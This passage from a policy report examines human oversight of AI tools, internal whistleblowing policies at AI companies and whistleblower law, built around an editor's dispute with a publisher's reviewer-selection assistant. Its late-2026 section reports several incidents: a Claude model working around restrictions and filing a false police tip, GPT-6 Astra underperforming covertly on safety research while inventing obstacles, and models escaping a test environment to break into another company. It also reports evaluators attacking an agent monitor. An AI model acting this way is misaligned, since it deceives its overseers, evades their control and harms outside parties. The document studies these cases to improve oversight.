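Later work is more encouraging about people who have information of their own. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial involving 4,681 children reported to child protective services in an American county. For some families, teams of social workers could consult a risk score before deciding whether to investigate, but they did not have to look at it or follow it. Children in these families had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation did not change.

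The teams' notes suggest that the score drew their attention to changes in a family's situation. The teams did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores, and the benefits were concentrated in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to estimate this because letting the algorithm decide by itself was not legal or practical.

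Courts offer some similar evidence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges often override algorithms and that some judges outperform the algorithm. The value of a right to overrule software may therefore depend heavily on who holds it.

### Whether a person improves on the AI alone

Letting people overrule software could make results worse if the software would do better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Together they did better than the person alone when the person was the better of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

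Their October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI. People using AI outperformed people working without it by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people using AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Results varied widely between experiments. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the researchers treat that finding as exploratory.

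A 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gave half of its 50 doctors access to a language model. The doctors with access scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

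Models have improved since most of these experiments, so human changes may now do more harm on tasks where the AI was already ahead. Choosing reviewers may or may not be one of those tasks. AIRA can search far more researchers than Okun could know, but Okun knows the field and may know who understands a method or has a grudge against the authors.

### An invented example

Suppose a tool makes 100 choices and gets 10 wrong. An editor checks them all and corrects 6 of the 10 mistakes, leaving 4. The editor also wrongly reverses 5 percent of the 90 good choices, which adds 4.5 errors on average. That makes 8.5 errors, only 1.5 fewer than without the editor.

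Suppose the system undoes half of the editor's good reversals and half of the bad ones. Three of the six corrections disappear, so 7 of the original mistakes remain. Half of the editor's own mistakes disappear too, leaving 2.25, so the total rises to 9.25.

| | Tool's mistakes left | Editor's mistakes added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The editor checks and every reversal holds | 4 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
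| The system undoes half of the reversals | 7 | 2.25 | 9.25 |

The editor helps only when they correct more mistakes than they introduce. In this example, an editor who reversed 6.7 percent of the good choices would bring no net benefit. A better tool is harder to improve on. If it got only 5 choices wrong and the editor's habits stayed the same, 2 of those mistakes would remain and the editor would add 4.75, for a total of 6.75. The publisher would then do better to accept all the tool's choices, and even undoing some of the editor's reversals would reduce the errors.

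But some errors do more harm than others. An unqualified reviewer may let a bad paper through, while rejecting a suitable reviewer may only delay the process by a few days. If each of the tool's mistakes is three times as harmful as each of the editor's, checking reduces the harm from 30 units to 16.5. If the system undoes half of the editor's reversals, the harm rises to 23.25. An editor who is somewhat too suspicious can therefore still reduce the total harm.

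### When the tool chooses the reviewers

Software can influence an editor's decision even if it cannot accept or reject papers, because the editor decides largely from what the reviewers report. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent. Suppose peer reviewers caught flaws at the same rates, and two of them independently read a paper with one serious flaw. The editor would have about a 31 percent chance of hearing about the flaw if both reviewers were beginners, and about an 82 percent chance if both were advanced.

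The beginner group had only six people and the advanced group seven, and reviewing a neuroscience paper is not like debugging Python. But the example shows that the choice of reviewers can matter a lot even when the editor's formal power stays the same. The editor also cannot count on weak reviewers to admit that they lack the expertise, because the less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its mistakes, even on questions with a clear right answer.

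The timing rules can also affect who reviews a paper. If the software closes the remaining invitations once enough people have accepted, an expert who needs a few days to consider the request may never get to read the paper. The editor would then decide on the advice of whoever accepted first.

Replacing unsuitable reviewers helps when the mismatch is obvious and the new invitation stays open. It helps less when a reviewer works in roughly the right field but doesn't know the particular method. An editor who had chosen that reviewer personally would probably know about the gap and could ask someone else to check the method.

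### Where a stop control is worth having

The child-protection studies support giving people a stop control when they have information the software lacks. The deleted databases and photographs illustrate why a stop control is also useful when the software's mistakes are hard to undo. Less human intervention makes sense when the software performs better alone and the person has little to add, which may be true of some diagnostic tasks and of routine checks such as finding copied text.

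Choosing reviewers for a specialised paper fits the first description fairly well, so the evidence leans towards letting editors pause the tool for a single manuscript. That evidence is indirect, because these experiments tested whether people could judge a tool's answers, not whether a pause button helped. Frontiers could run a trial like Grimon and Mills's by offering a prominent pause button on randomly chosen manuscripts, then comparing delays and review quality with those for the other manuscripts.

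Letting editors keep their own invitations open is easier to justify. They wouldn't have to judge the software's choices, and the usual downside would be one more review than the paper needed.

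## Whether internal reporting gets AI concerns acted on

Staff who can't pause a tool themselves have to persuade someone who can. Employers usually want them to raise concerns internally first, and most people do. This can be the fastest way to get a tool fixed if the complaint reaches someone who understands the problem and has the power to act. The office that received Okun's complaint told him it had no such power.

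The leading AI companies have more elaborate procedures than Frontiers, and two have published theirs. Events in 2026 give some idea of how well those procedures work.

### Why companies want to hear first, and why staff hesitate

The people who built a system can often tell quickly whether a fault is serious, and may be able to fix it before it does harm. OpenAI (2026) makes a similar point in its Raising Concerns Policy, which calls resolving AI safety concerns "a high context endeavor". Companies also want to keep control. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes executives' fears that protecting whistleblowers could make a company unmanageable or give staff an excuse to release trade secrets.

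Internal reports may help the company too. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a 2020 study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. Firms with more reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This is only a correlation, and well-run firms may both encourage complaints and stay out of court. But it suggests that a manager shouldn't take a large number of complaints as a bad sign.

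The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit that supports AI company staff who want to raise concerns. It interviewed current and former staff and found that many did not know about or understand their employer's reporting system. One person in its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI gives no figures for these findings, and dissatisfied staff may have been more willing to answer.

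The figures on retaliation are more alarming. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that 75 percent of people who won whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission had first complained internally, as had the people in 95 percent of the retaliation cases that the commission documented. The first figure covers award winners and the second covers people whom employers allegedly punished, so together they can't show how much internal reporting raises the risk of retaliation. If they described the same population, people who complained internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as the rest. Still, internal reporting can expose people to retaliation by telling the employer about a complaint it might not otherwise have known about.

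The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to avoid internal channels in general, especially those run by a company's lawyers, who have to act in the company's interest when they receive a complaint. That advice suits someone with evidence of fraud better than an engineer who thinks a coding agent has too many permissions. The engineer mostly needs a colleague to change a setting, and going through a regulator would take far longer.

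### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after a public row over non-disclosure agreements that appeared to require staff to get permission before talking to regulators. The 12 January 2026 version is 13 pages long, up from three. It applies to employees, interns, agents, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. An appendix for the European Union adds former employees, job applicants and others where the law requires it. OpenAI asks contract workers to report concerns to their own employer first unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees.

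OpenAI handles misconduct and AI safety concerns in quite different ways:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Breaches of law or company policy, including intentional breaches of AI policies | A good-faith worry that a model or product could cause harm |
| Where to raise it | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the Integrity Line | Ordinary work discussions; Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time |
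| What happens next | A team without a conflict of interest establishes the facts and decides whether anyone broke a rule | Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
| Stated timetable | Acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days | None; Compliance tells the person when the review has ended |

The examples of safety concerns include unsafe outputs, gaps in testing, weak monitoring, and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for managing severe risks from its models. Compliance can pass a concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee, but OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

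Suppose an engineer finds that an internal coding agent keeps restoring a change she has rejected. Her team likes the agent's speed and tells her to accept the problem, so she reports it to Compliance. If the responsible managers knew about the problem when they decided to keep the agent, Compliance can close the matter, even if their decision was poor. The process is therefore much less effective against bad judgement than against decisions managers made without knowing about a problem. The policy also doesn't require anyone to pause the agent during the review.

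OpenAI has a reasonable motive for this. Many safety disagreements are honest differences over uncertain risks, and colleagues might stop discussing them if every objection led to an investigation of someone's conduct. But a company could still set a deadline for answering objections without blaming anyone.

OpenAI's Integrity Line accepts anonymous reports, and the company says it cannot access data that would reveal who sent them. Compliance can ask follow-up questions through the same system. Anonymity protects someone in a large department fairly well, but if only four people work with a tool, their manager may guess who complained about it.

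OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith. Its definition of retaliation includes subtle forms such as deliberately isolating a person, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Some such exclusion is necessary because a complaint shouldn't shield an employee from criticism of unrelated work, but it also gives a resentful manager an obvious excuse. For complaints such as harassment or retaliation, Compliance may check on the person 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes. Compliance might notice a sudden bad review this way, but not one at the end of the year.

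AIWI had reviewed the 2024 policy with outside experts and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new version at least partly meets eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy when the recommendations arrived. AIWI found that the new version still lacks an appeal process, a clear account of how independent Compliance is from executives, and a commitment to publish results. It also doubts that American employees could enforce the policy's promises beyond the rights the law already gives them.

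### What the other companies have disclosed

Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Other misconduct falls under separate policies, which Anthropic had not published when AIWI examined the first version of the published policy in December 2025. Under that version, staff could report anonymously through an outside service. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned that officer.

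In March 2026, Anthropic posted an update that added reporting channels and an informal way for staff to ask whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026). That should help staff who might otherwise say nothing because they are unsure whether a rule applies. But the engineer with the stubborn coding agent may find that it has not broken any rule. For cases like hers, Anthropic has described an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services and a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements, though forum posts are easy to ignore.

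Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, though Google's code of conduct is public. The best information comes from its answers to a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI. Google DeepMind told the institute that it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the person who made the report may escalate it internally or take it to a regulator. On paper this is the best timetable of any of these companies, but outsiders can't read the internal policies behind it.

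xAI gave much weaker answers to the same survey. Its policy explicitly covered only breaches of law and regulation, set no timetable, and named none of the listed forms of retaliation. A worry about a legal but dangerous tool would apparently fall outside it.

Meta did not answer in 2025 but did in 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Meta has an unpublished whistleblower policy for its staff and is developing a separate procedure for AI risks. Staff will be able to report anonymously, and every report will go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. They can presumably act quickly, but the Chief AI Officer is also likely to be responsible for the system being reported, and the description mentions no way to keep a report from that person.

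### The Future of Life Institute's ratings

The institute scores the policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items in five categories: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, governance of the system, and provisions specific to AI. It took most of the items from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive. The overall score is the average of the five category scores.

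| Company | July 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) also gave a score of 8.35 to a model policy based on an international standard, so even the best companies could improve. The order of the top three means very little, because just one of the eight items on reporting channels can change a company's total by 0.25, which is more than the gap between first and third place in November 2025.

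At least one of those items looks wrong. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 0 for a system that lets investigators and anonymous reporters write to each other. OpenAI's policy describes such a system, and the institute had given the company 10 for it in November. Restoring the 10 would raise OpenAI's 2026 score to about 5.6, level with Google DeepMind. OpenAI also received full marks in 2026 for its timetable, although its policy applies it only to misconduct.

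The larger problem is that missing information scores 0. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was the only American company of the five that didn't answer the 2025 survey. Meta's score more than doubled once it answered. It may have improved its policy, or the institute may have learned more about it. xAI stopped answering in 2026, and the institute reused its earlier reply. The institute can't verify companies' answers and has to assume they are truthful.

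A good policy also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Meta went to an arbitrator to stop a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called Meta's policy scores reasonable but thought its enforcement of her non-disparagement agreement undermined them. At OpenAI, an executive lost her job in January 2026 after opposing a planned erotica feature. The company cited sexual discrimination as the reason, and outsiders can't easily tell whether her objection played any part. As of late 2025, the institute knew of no recent retaliation cases at Anthropic, which could mean that staff feel safe or that nobody has gone public.

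In the November 2025 ratings, no company scored any points for letting people appeal the outcome of an investigation. In 2026 only Google DeepMind did, with 5 out of 10. Every company got 0 in both editions for measuring whether its reporting system works. None of the 29 items covers the power to pause a tool while the company considers a report, so a company could score 10 on every item and still leave a dangerous tool running for three months.

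### The campaign for publication

AIWI began a campaign in July 2025 to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and more than 35 individuals and organisations have joined it. The group distinguishes two levels of openness. At Level 1, a company publishes the full policy, including who investigates reports and how long they have. At Level 2, it also publishes results, such as how many reports it received, how it resolved them, how many people complained of retaliation, and how many of those who made reports later left the company.

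Under Level 1, staff can read the rules without asking their manager, and lawyers can find the gaps. OpenAI's rewrite shows that publishing the rules can be useful, though AIWI was not solely responsible for it. AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing, because a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets. ASML, Heineken and ABN Amro already publish theirs. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 percent also published statistics on their cases.

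Level 2 is more valuable because a policy is only a promise. If a company reported receiving 40 safety concerns in a year and changing something after 15 of them, staff would have a reason to use the channel. If it reported none, staff might suspect that nobody trusts the channel. No leading AI company appears to publish such figures regularly. Anthropic has come closest by committing to monitor compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews.

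Companies have said very little about why they keep their policies private. When the 2025 survey asked for a reason, xAI left the space blank. Anthropic, which had not yet published its policy, answered that it expected to share more soon. Google DeepMind pointed to Google's code of conduct, which it may consider sufficient. Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) did not answer Transformer's questions. Another company, which AIWI declined to name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

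Companies have some good reasons to be cautious about publishing figures on internal reports. In a small company, detailed statistics could identify the person who complained. Journalists might also treat a high number of reports as a scandal, which would punish companies that encourage staff to speak up. A company could deal with both problems by publishing only annual totals with a short explanation, and neither problem is a good reason to hide the policy itself.

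### Two disclosures in late 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody at the company intended. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

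In one of these cases, in July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to find and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

It is unclear how much of that delay had to do with staff reporting, because no public account appears to trace who first saw the problem or whom they told. If nobody at Anthropic noticed the tip in July, the failure was in monitoring, and a better whistleblowing policy would not have helped. If an engineer noticed and the report stalled, the internal channel failed. The case shows that a company can't rely on staff complaints to find out what its agents are doing, because agents do much of their work with no person watching.

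*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that staff noticed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when it was helping with safety research. OpenAI then compared matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16 percent when it was framed as capabilities research. The company's automated monitors had mostly missed the problem.

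This is encouraging, since people noticed something that the software hadn't detected, and the company tested their impression and published the result. It is not publicly known whether they used the Integrity Line or told their colleagues, how long the company took to respond, or whether anyone could have paused the model's safety work in the meantime. OpenAI's policy encourages people to raise such concerns in ordinary discussion, so they probably did that here.

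The concern was also easy for OpenAI to welcome, because a model that quietly does bad work wastes the company's money. Staff and managers therefore wanted the same thing. AIWI advises insiders to consider whether a report fits their leaders' commercial aims before making it. A concern that would delay a profitable launch would be a harder test of internal reporting, but the public is much less likely to hear about concerns that managers turned down.

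Outside evaluators can find some of what internal reports miss. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials in which AI companies let independent evaluators work with their internal systems. In March 2026 a researcher from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and METR found several weaknesses the company had not known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The evaluators couldn't question the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

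### A workable escalation route

Charnock and colleagues also propose a way to escalate what such evaluators find. Findings would go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, who would be formally accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and the worst would go to a government body if everything else had failed. The company would also publish which recommendations it will adopt and how.

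They designed this for outside experts with a contract and a public report, who are hard to ignore. An employee or a volunteer editor has neither, so a route for staff needs a few more safeguards. It could have seven steps:

1. **Receipt.** A named person confirms the report, within a day if the tool is still acting, and notes what the reporter wants stopped.
2. **Pause.** That person can pause the tool for the case in hand, such as one manuscript or one agent's access to a database.
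3. **Decision.** Someone who understands the tool but doesn't own it decides what to do. Their bonus should not depend on how widely staff use it.
4. **Deadline.** The decision has a fixed date. If the date passes, the pause continues and the complaint moves up a level automatically.
5. **Reasoned reply.** The reporter learns what the company decided, on what evidence, and what will change.
6. **Appeal.** The reporter can take a refusal to a board committee or another body outside the management line, and the most serious cases can go on to a public authority.
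7. **Record.** The company logs each report and its outcome, looks for repeats, and publishes yearly totals.

OpenAI's policy provides for concerns to be received and partly recorded, since Compliance tracks each one. Compliance can send a case to the board's committee, but the employee has no stated right to insist on that. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is not fully independent, because the company's leaders can overrule it. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to remove that power. It has also said it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

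Companies will resist the pause more than any other step. Staff could misuse it, and stopping an agent that hundreds of engineers rely on would be expensive. The pause should therefore be as small as the problem allows. The engineer in the earlier example only needs the coding agent to leave her file alone until somebody decides who is right.

The deadline matters almost as much, because otherwise an organisation can defeat a complaint by doing nothing. The guest editors who complained to Frontiers in 2022 gave up waiting for the solution its chief executive editor had promised. If their complaint had moved up automatically once his deadline passed, somebody would have had to either act on it or refuse.

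### The Frontiers complaint under this route

The table compares these steps with Okun's account of what happened to him.

| Step | Under the route | In Okun's case |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The office logs that AIRA has invited people he considers unqualified | The office told him to ignore the invitations and keep looking |
| Pause | The office stops automatic invitations and cancellations for this manuscript | Nobody offered a pause, though Fenter says one existed |
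| Decision | A senior editor outside the team that runs AIRA judges whether the reviewers are suitable | Office staff answered, and told him they could not turn the assistant off |
| Deadline | Two working days, with the pause in force until then | No known deadline; AIRA revoked his other invitations after one expert accepted |
| Reasoned reply | Frontiers explains the rule for cancelling invitations and whether it will change | Vague promises of future improvements |
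| Appeal | The chief executive editor, then the Committee on Publication Ethics | The guidelines give no further step; Fenter responded publicly after Okun resigned |
| Record | The log links his complaint to similar ones from other editors | Frontiers began an internal review and has published no result |

Okun complained about the automatic invitations before AIRA cancelled his own. If the office had paused both functions when he first complained, his experts would have kept their invitations, and the incident that made him resign would not have happened. The pause would have delayed one paper by perhaps two days.

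A small team at Frontiers could handle complaints like this, though the publisher might object that it can't hold a hearing for each unhappy editor. If editors complained in this way about one in a hundred of its roughly 85,000 manuscripts a year, the team would receive 850 cases, or three or four each working day. It could deal with most of them in minutes by pausing the invitations and checking two researchers' publication lists.

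The senior editor might have found the two reviewers suitable, and Frontiers might have kept its rule on cancellations. Okun could still have resigned, but he would have known what the rule was and who had chosen it, and Frontiers would have had his reasons in writing before they appeared on social media.

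## Whether the law protects people who report outside

Okun announced his dispute with Frontiers on social media without risking his salary. An employee who makes a similar dispute public may be fired or sued, and legal protection depends mostly on the subject of the complaint. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and some also cover certain dangers to the public. Many objections to AI tools concern neither. It is usually lawful to run software that picks weak reviewers, a chatbot that garbles news stories, or a coding agent with too many permissions.

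The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Laws for private-sector workers generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing and seldom cover AI safety. The most important existing law for staff at AI companies is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. The section protects employees who report a breach of any law, but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law.

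### OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 letter

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. He refused, even though this put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using such agreements to suppress criticism about risk, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, and not to punish staff who went public after other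 routes had failed.

Kokotajlo kept his shares mainly because of publicity rather than legal protection. Someone with a less newsworthy complaint about a less famous company could not count on the same attention.

### California's SB 53

California passed the first law to address this problem, SB 53. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

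The older section 1102.5 protects any employee of a frontier developer in California who reports a breach of SB 53. But SB 53 protects only a "covered employee" who reports a danger that breaks no law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

It is unclear how many people SB 53 protects. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a broad reading could cover everyone who works on information security, because stolen model weights can count as a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might cover only a few members of the safety team. The law does not cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. Some of these limits came from late amendments that the sponsors accepted. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower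 Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that these amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

The danger also has to be extreme. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

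- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The escape would fit the second and third categories, but an OpenAI engineer who foresaw it would also have needed reason to expect mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, which a break-in at one company probably wouldn't cause. A risk of many separate accidents might not count either, since no single one would reach the threshold.

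Under SB 53, a covered employee may take such a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The law does not explicitly protect anyone who tells the press or the public, even when the danger is imminent.

Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The person who reported gets a monthly update, and the company's officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter. If a report accuses one of them, the company does not have to show it to that person. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to claim protection from retaliation. The law also doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to work out who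 sent an anonymous report.

An employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that the report contributed to the employer's action. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues. The fines for retaliation are much smaller than those for safety violations. A company can be fined $10,000 per violation for retaliation, while a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety framework.

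Those frameworks partly close the gap for lawful but dangerous tools. A large developer has to publish how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that models used inside the company will get around its oversight, and then follow what it has published. If it skips a test it promised, it breaks the law, and any employee can report that without estimating how many people might die. But companies write their own frameworks and can make the promises vague.

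A protected report may still achieve little. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken the law. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised yearly summary of these reports, which should give the first public evidence of how often staff use the law.

### The EU Directive and Article 87

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects employees, self-employed contractors, job applicants, former staff and volunteers who learn of a breach through their work. They can report internally or go straight to an authority. They can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they have reason to think the danger is imminent or an official report would be useless. Once someone shows that they reported and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason.

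The EU Whistleblower Directive protects reports about breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety and data protection. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to reports about breaches of the Act. The extension took effect in August 2026 for employees whose contracts fall under EU law, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

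But people can only report breaches of rules that are in force. The Act's human oversight requirements for high-risk systems do not take effect until December 2027, so a company that gives nobody a way to stop the system is not yet breaking them. The rules for general-purpose models already apply, which makes Article 87 more useful to someone at an AI developer than to someone at a publisher.

The European AI Office, which supervises those models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and in any official EU language, but it can't undo a dismissal if the company works out who they are.

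Companies can also promise more than the Directive requires. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but Meta did not. Signatories agree not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from their models, provided the person has reasonable grounds to believe it is true. This commitment covers risks as well as breaches, so it is closer to what the 2024 letter requested.

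### The federal bill and New York's law

In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its committee on health, education, labour and pensions. In June 2026, wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) still listed the referral as the latest action, even though 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in favour of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

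That same month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law involving AI, or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, the attorney general, a member of Congress or a manager. Someone who won a retaliation case would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the person into private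 arbitration first.

The weakest part of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act is probably the phrase "appropriately respond". If an engineer warns that an internal agent could disable a hospital's network, and the company sets up a monthly meeting to discuss it, the engineer may have to prove both that the danger is real and that the meeting was an inadequate response. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recommend deleting the phrase because federal whistleblower law has no precedent for it and courts would take years to settle its meaning. They support the bill, and one of them founded AIWI and another works there, so their criticism of the bill is stronger evidence than their praise.

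The bill would also do little for people who have not yet spoken. It would cancel a confidentiality agreement only after someone had made a protected report, and employees who have signed one may not know that it is unenforceable. American securities rules make it an offence to impose such an agreement at all, and one company paid an $18 million penalty in the 2024 fiscal year. Sayidali and colleagues want the same rule for AI, and a sentence expressly barring companies from taking back shares, as OpenAI threatened to do to Kokotajlo.

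New York's law is already broader than California's. Section 740 of its Labor Law covers contractors as well as employees and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. LawAI notes that a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough. New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53 but requires faster incident reports, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Staff in the state will then be able to report breaches of more legal duties.

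Congress could also weaken the state laws. A House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft would also override them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). SB 53 has a clause under which it gives way to federal law. California's section 1102.5 would probably survive because it is a general employment law, but employees would have fewer breaches to report under it if SB 53's duties disappeared.

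### An unpaid British editor at a Swiss publisher

Okun's case involves at least two legal systems, and neither protects him much. In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to health or safety, or certain other wrongs. Okun is a worker at the University of Nottingham. The Act also covers disclosures about wrongdoing by organisations other than the employer, so he could go to an employment tribunal if the university punished him for a qualifying report about Frontiers.

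But an unpaid editor is very unlikely to count as a worker of the publisher, so if Frontiers removed him for complaining, he would probably have no whistleblowing claim against it. His complaint might not qualify anyway, because choosing badly matched reviewers for a paper on neuronal networks doesn't obviously endanger anyone or break a legal obligation, though it might for a paper about a drug trial.

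Swiss law offers even less protection. Switzerland has no dedicated whistleblower law for the private sector, and its parliament rejected a proposed one in 2020. Employees owe their employer loyalty and confidentiality, and the courts generally expect them to complain to the employer first, then to the authorities, and to the public only as a last resort. An employee who wins a case for abusive dismissal can receive up to six months' pay but not the job back. This remedy doesn't help an editor who has no employment contract or salary.

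The EU Directive covers volunteers, but it does not apply in Britain or Switzerland, which are outside the EU. An unpaid editor working in Amsterdam for a Dutch publisher would be better protected, at least if the complaint concerned a breach of EU law such as the misuse of reviewers' personal data. The American bill would not protect unpaid editors, because it defines an employer as someone who pays for the work.

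Okun could also be sued for defamation or for revealing confidential details of a manuscript, and whistleblower law would probably not help him defend himself.

### A journalist in the United States

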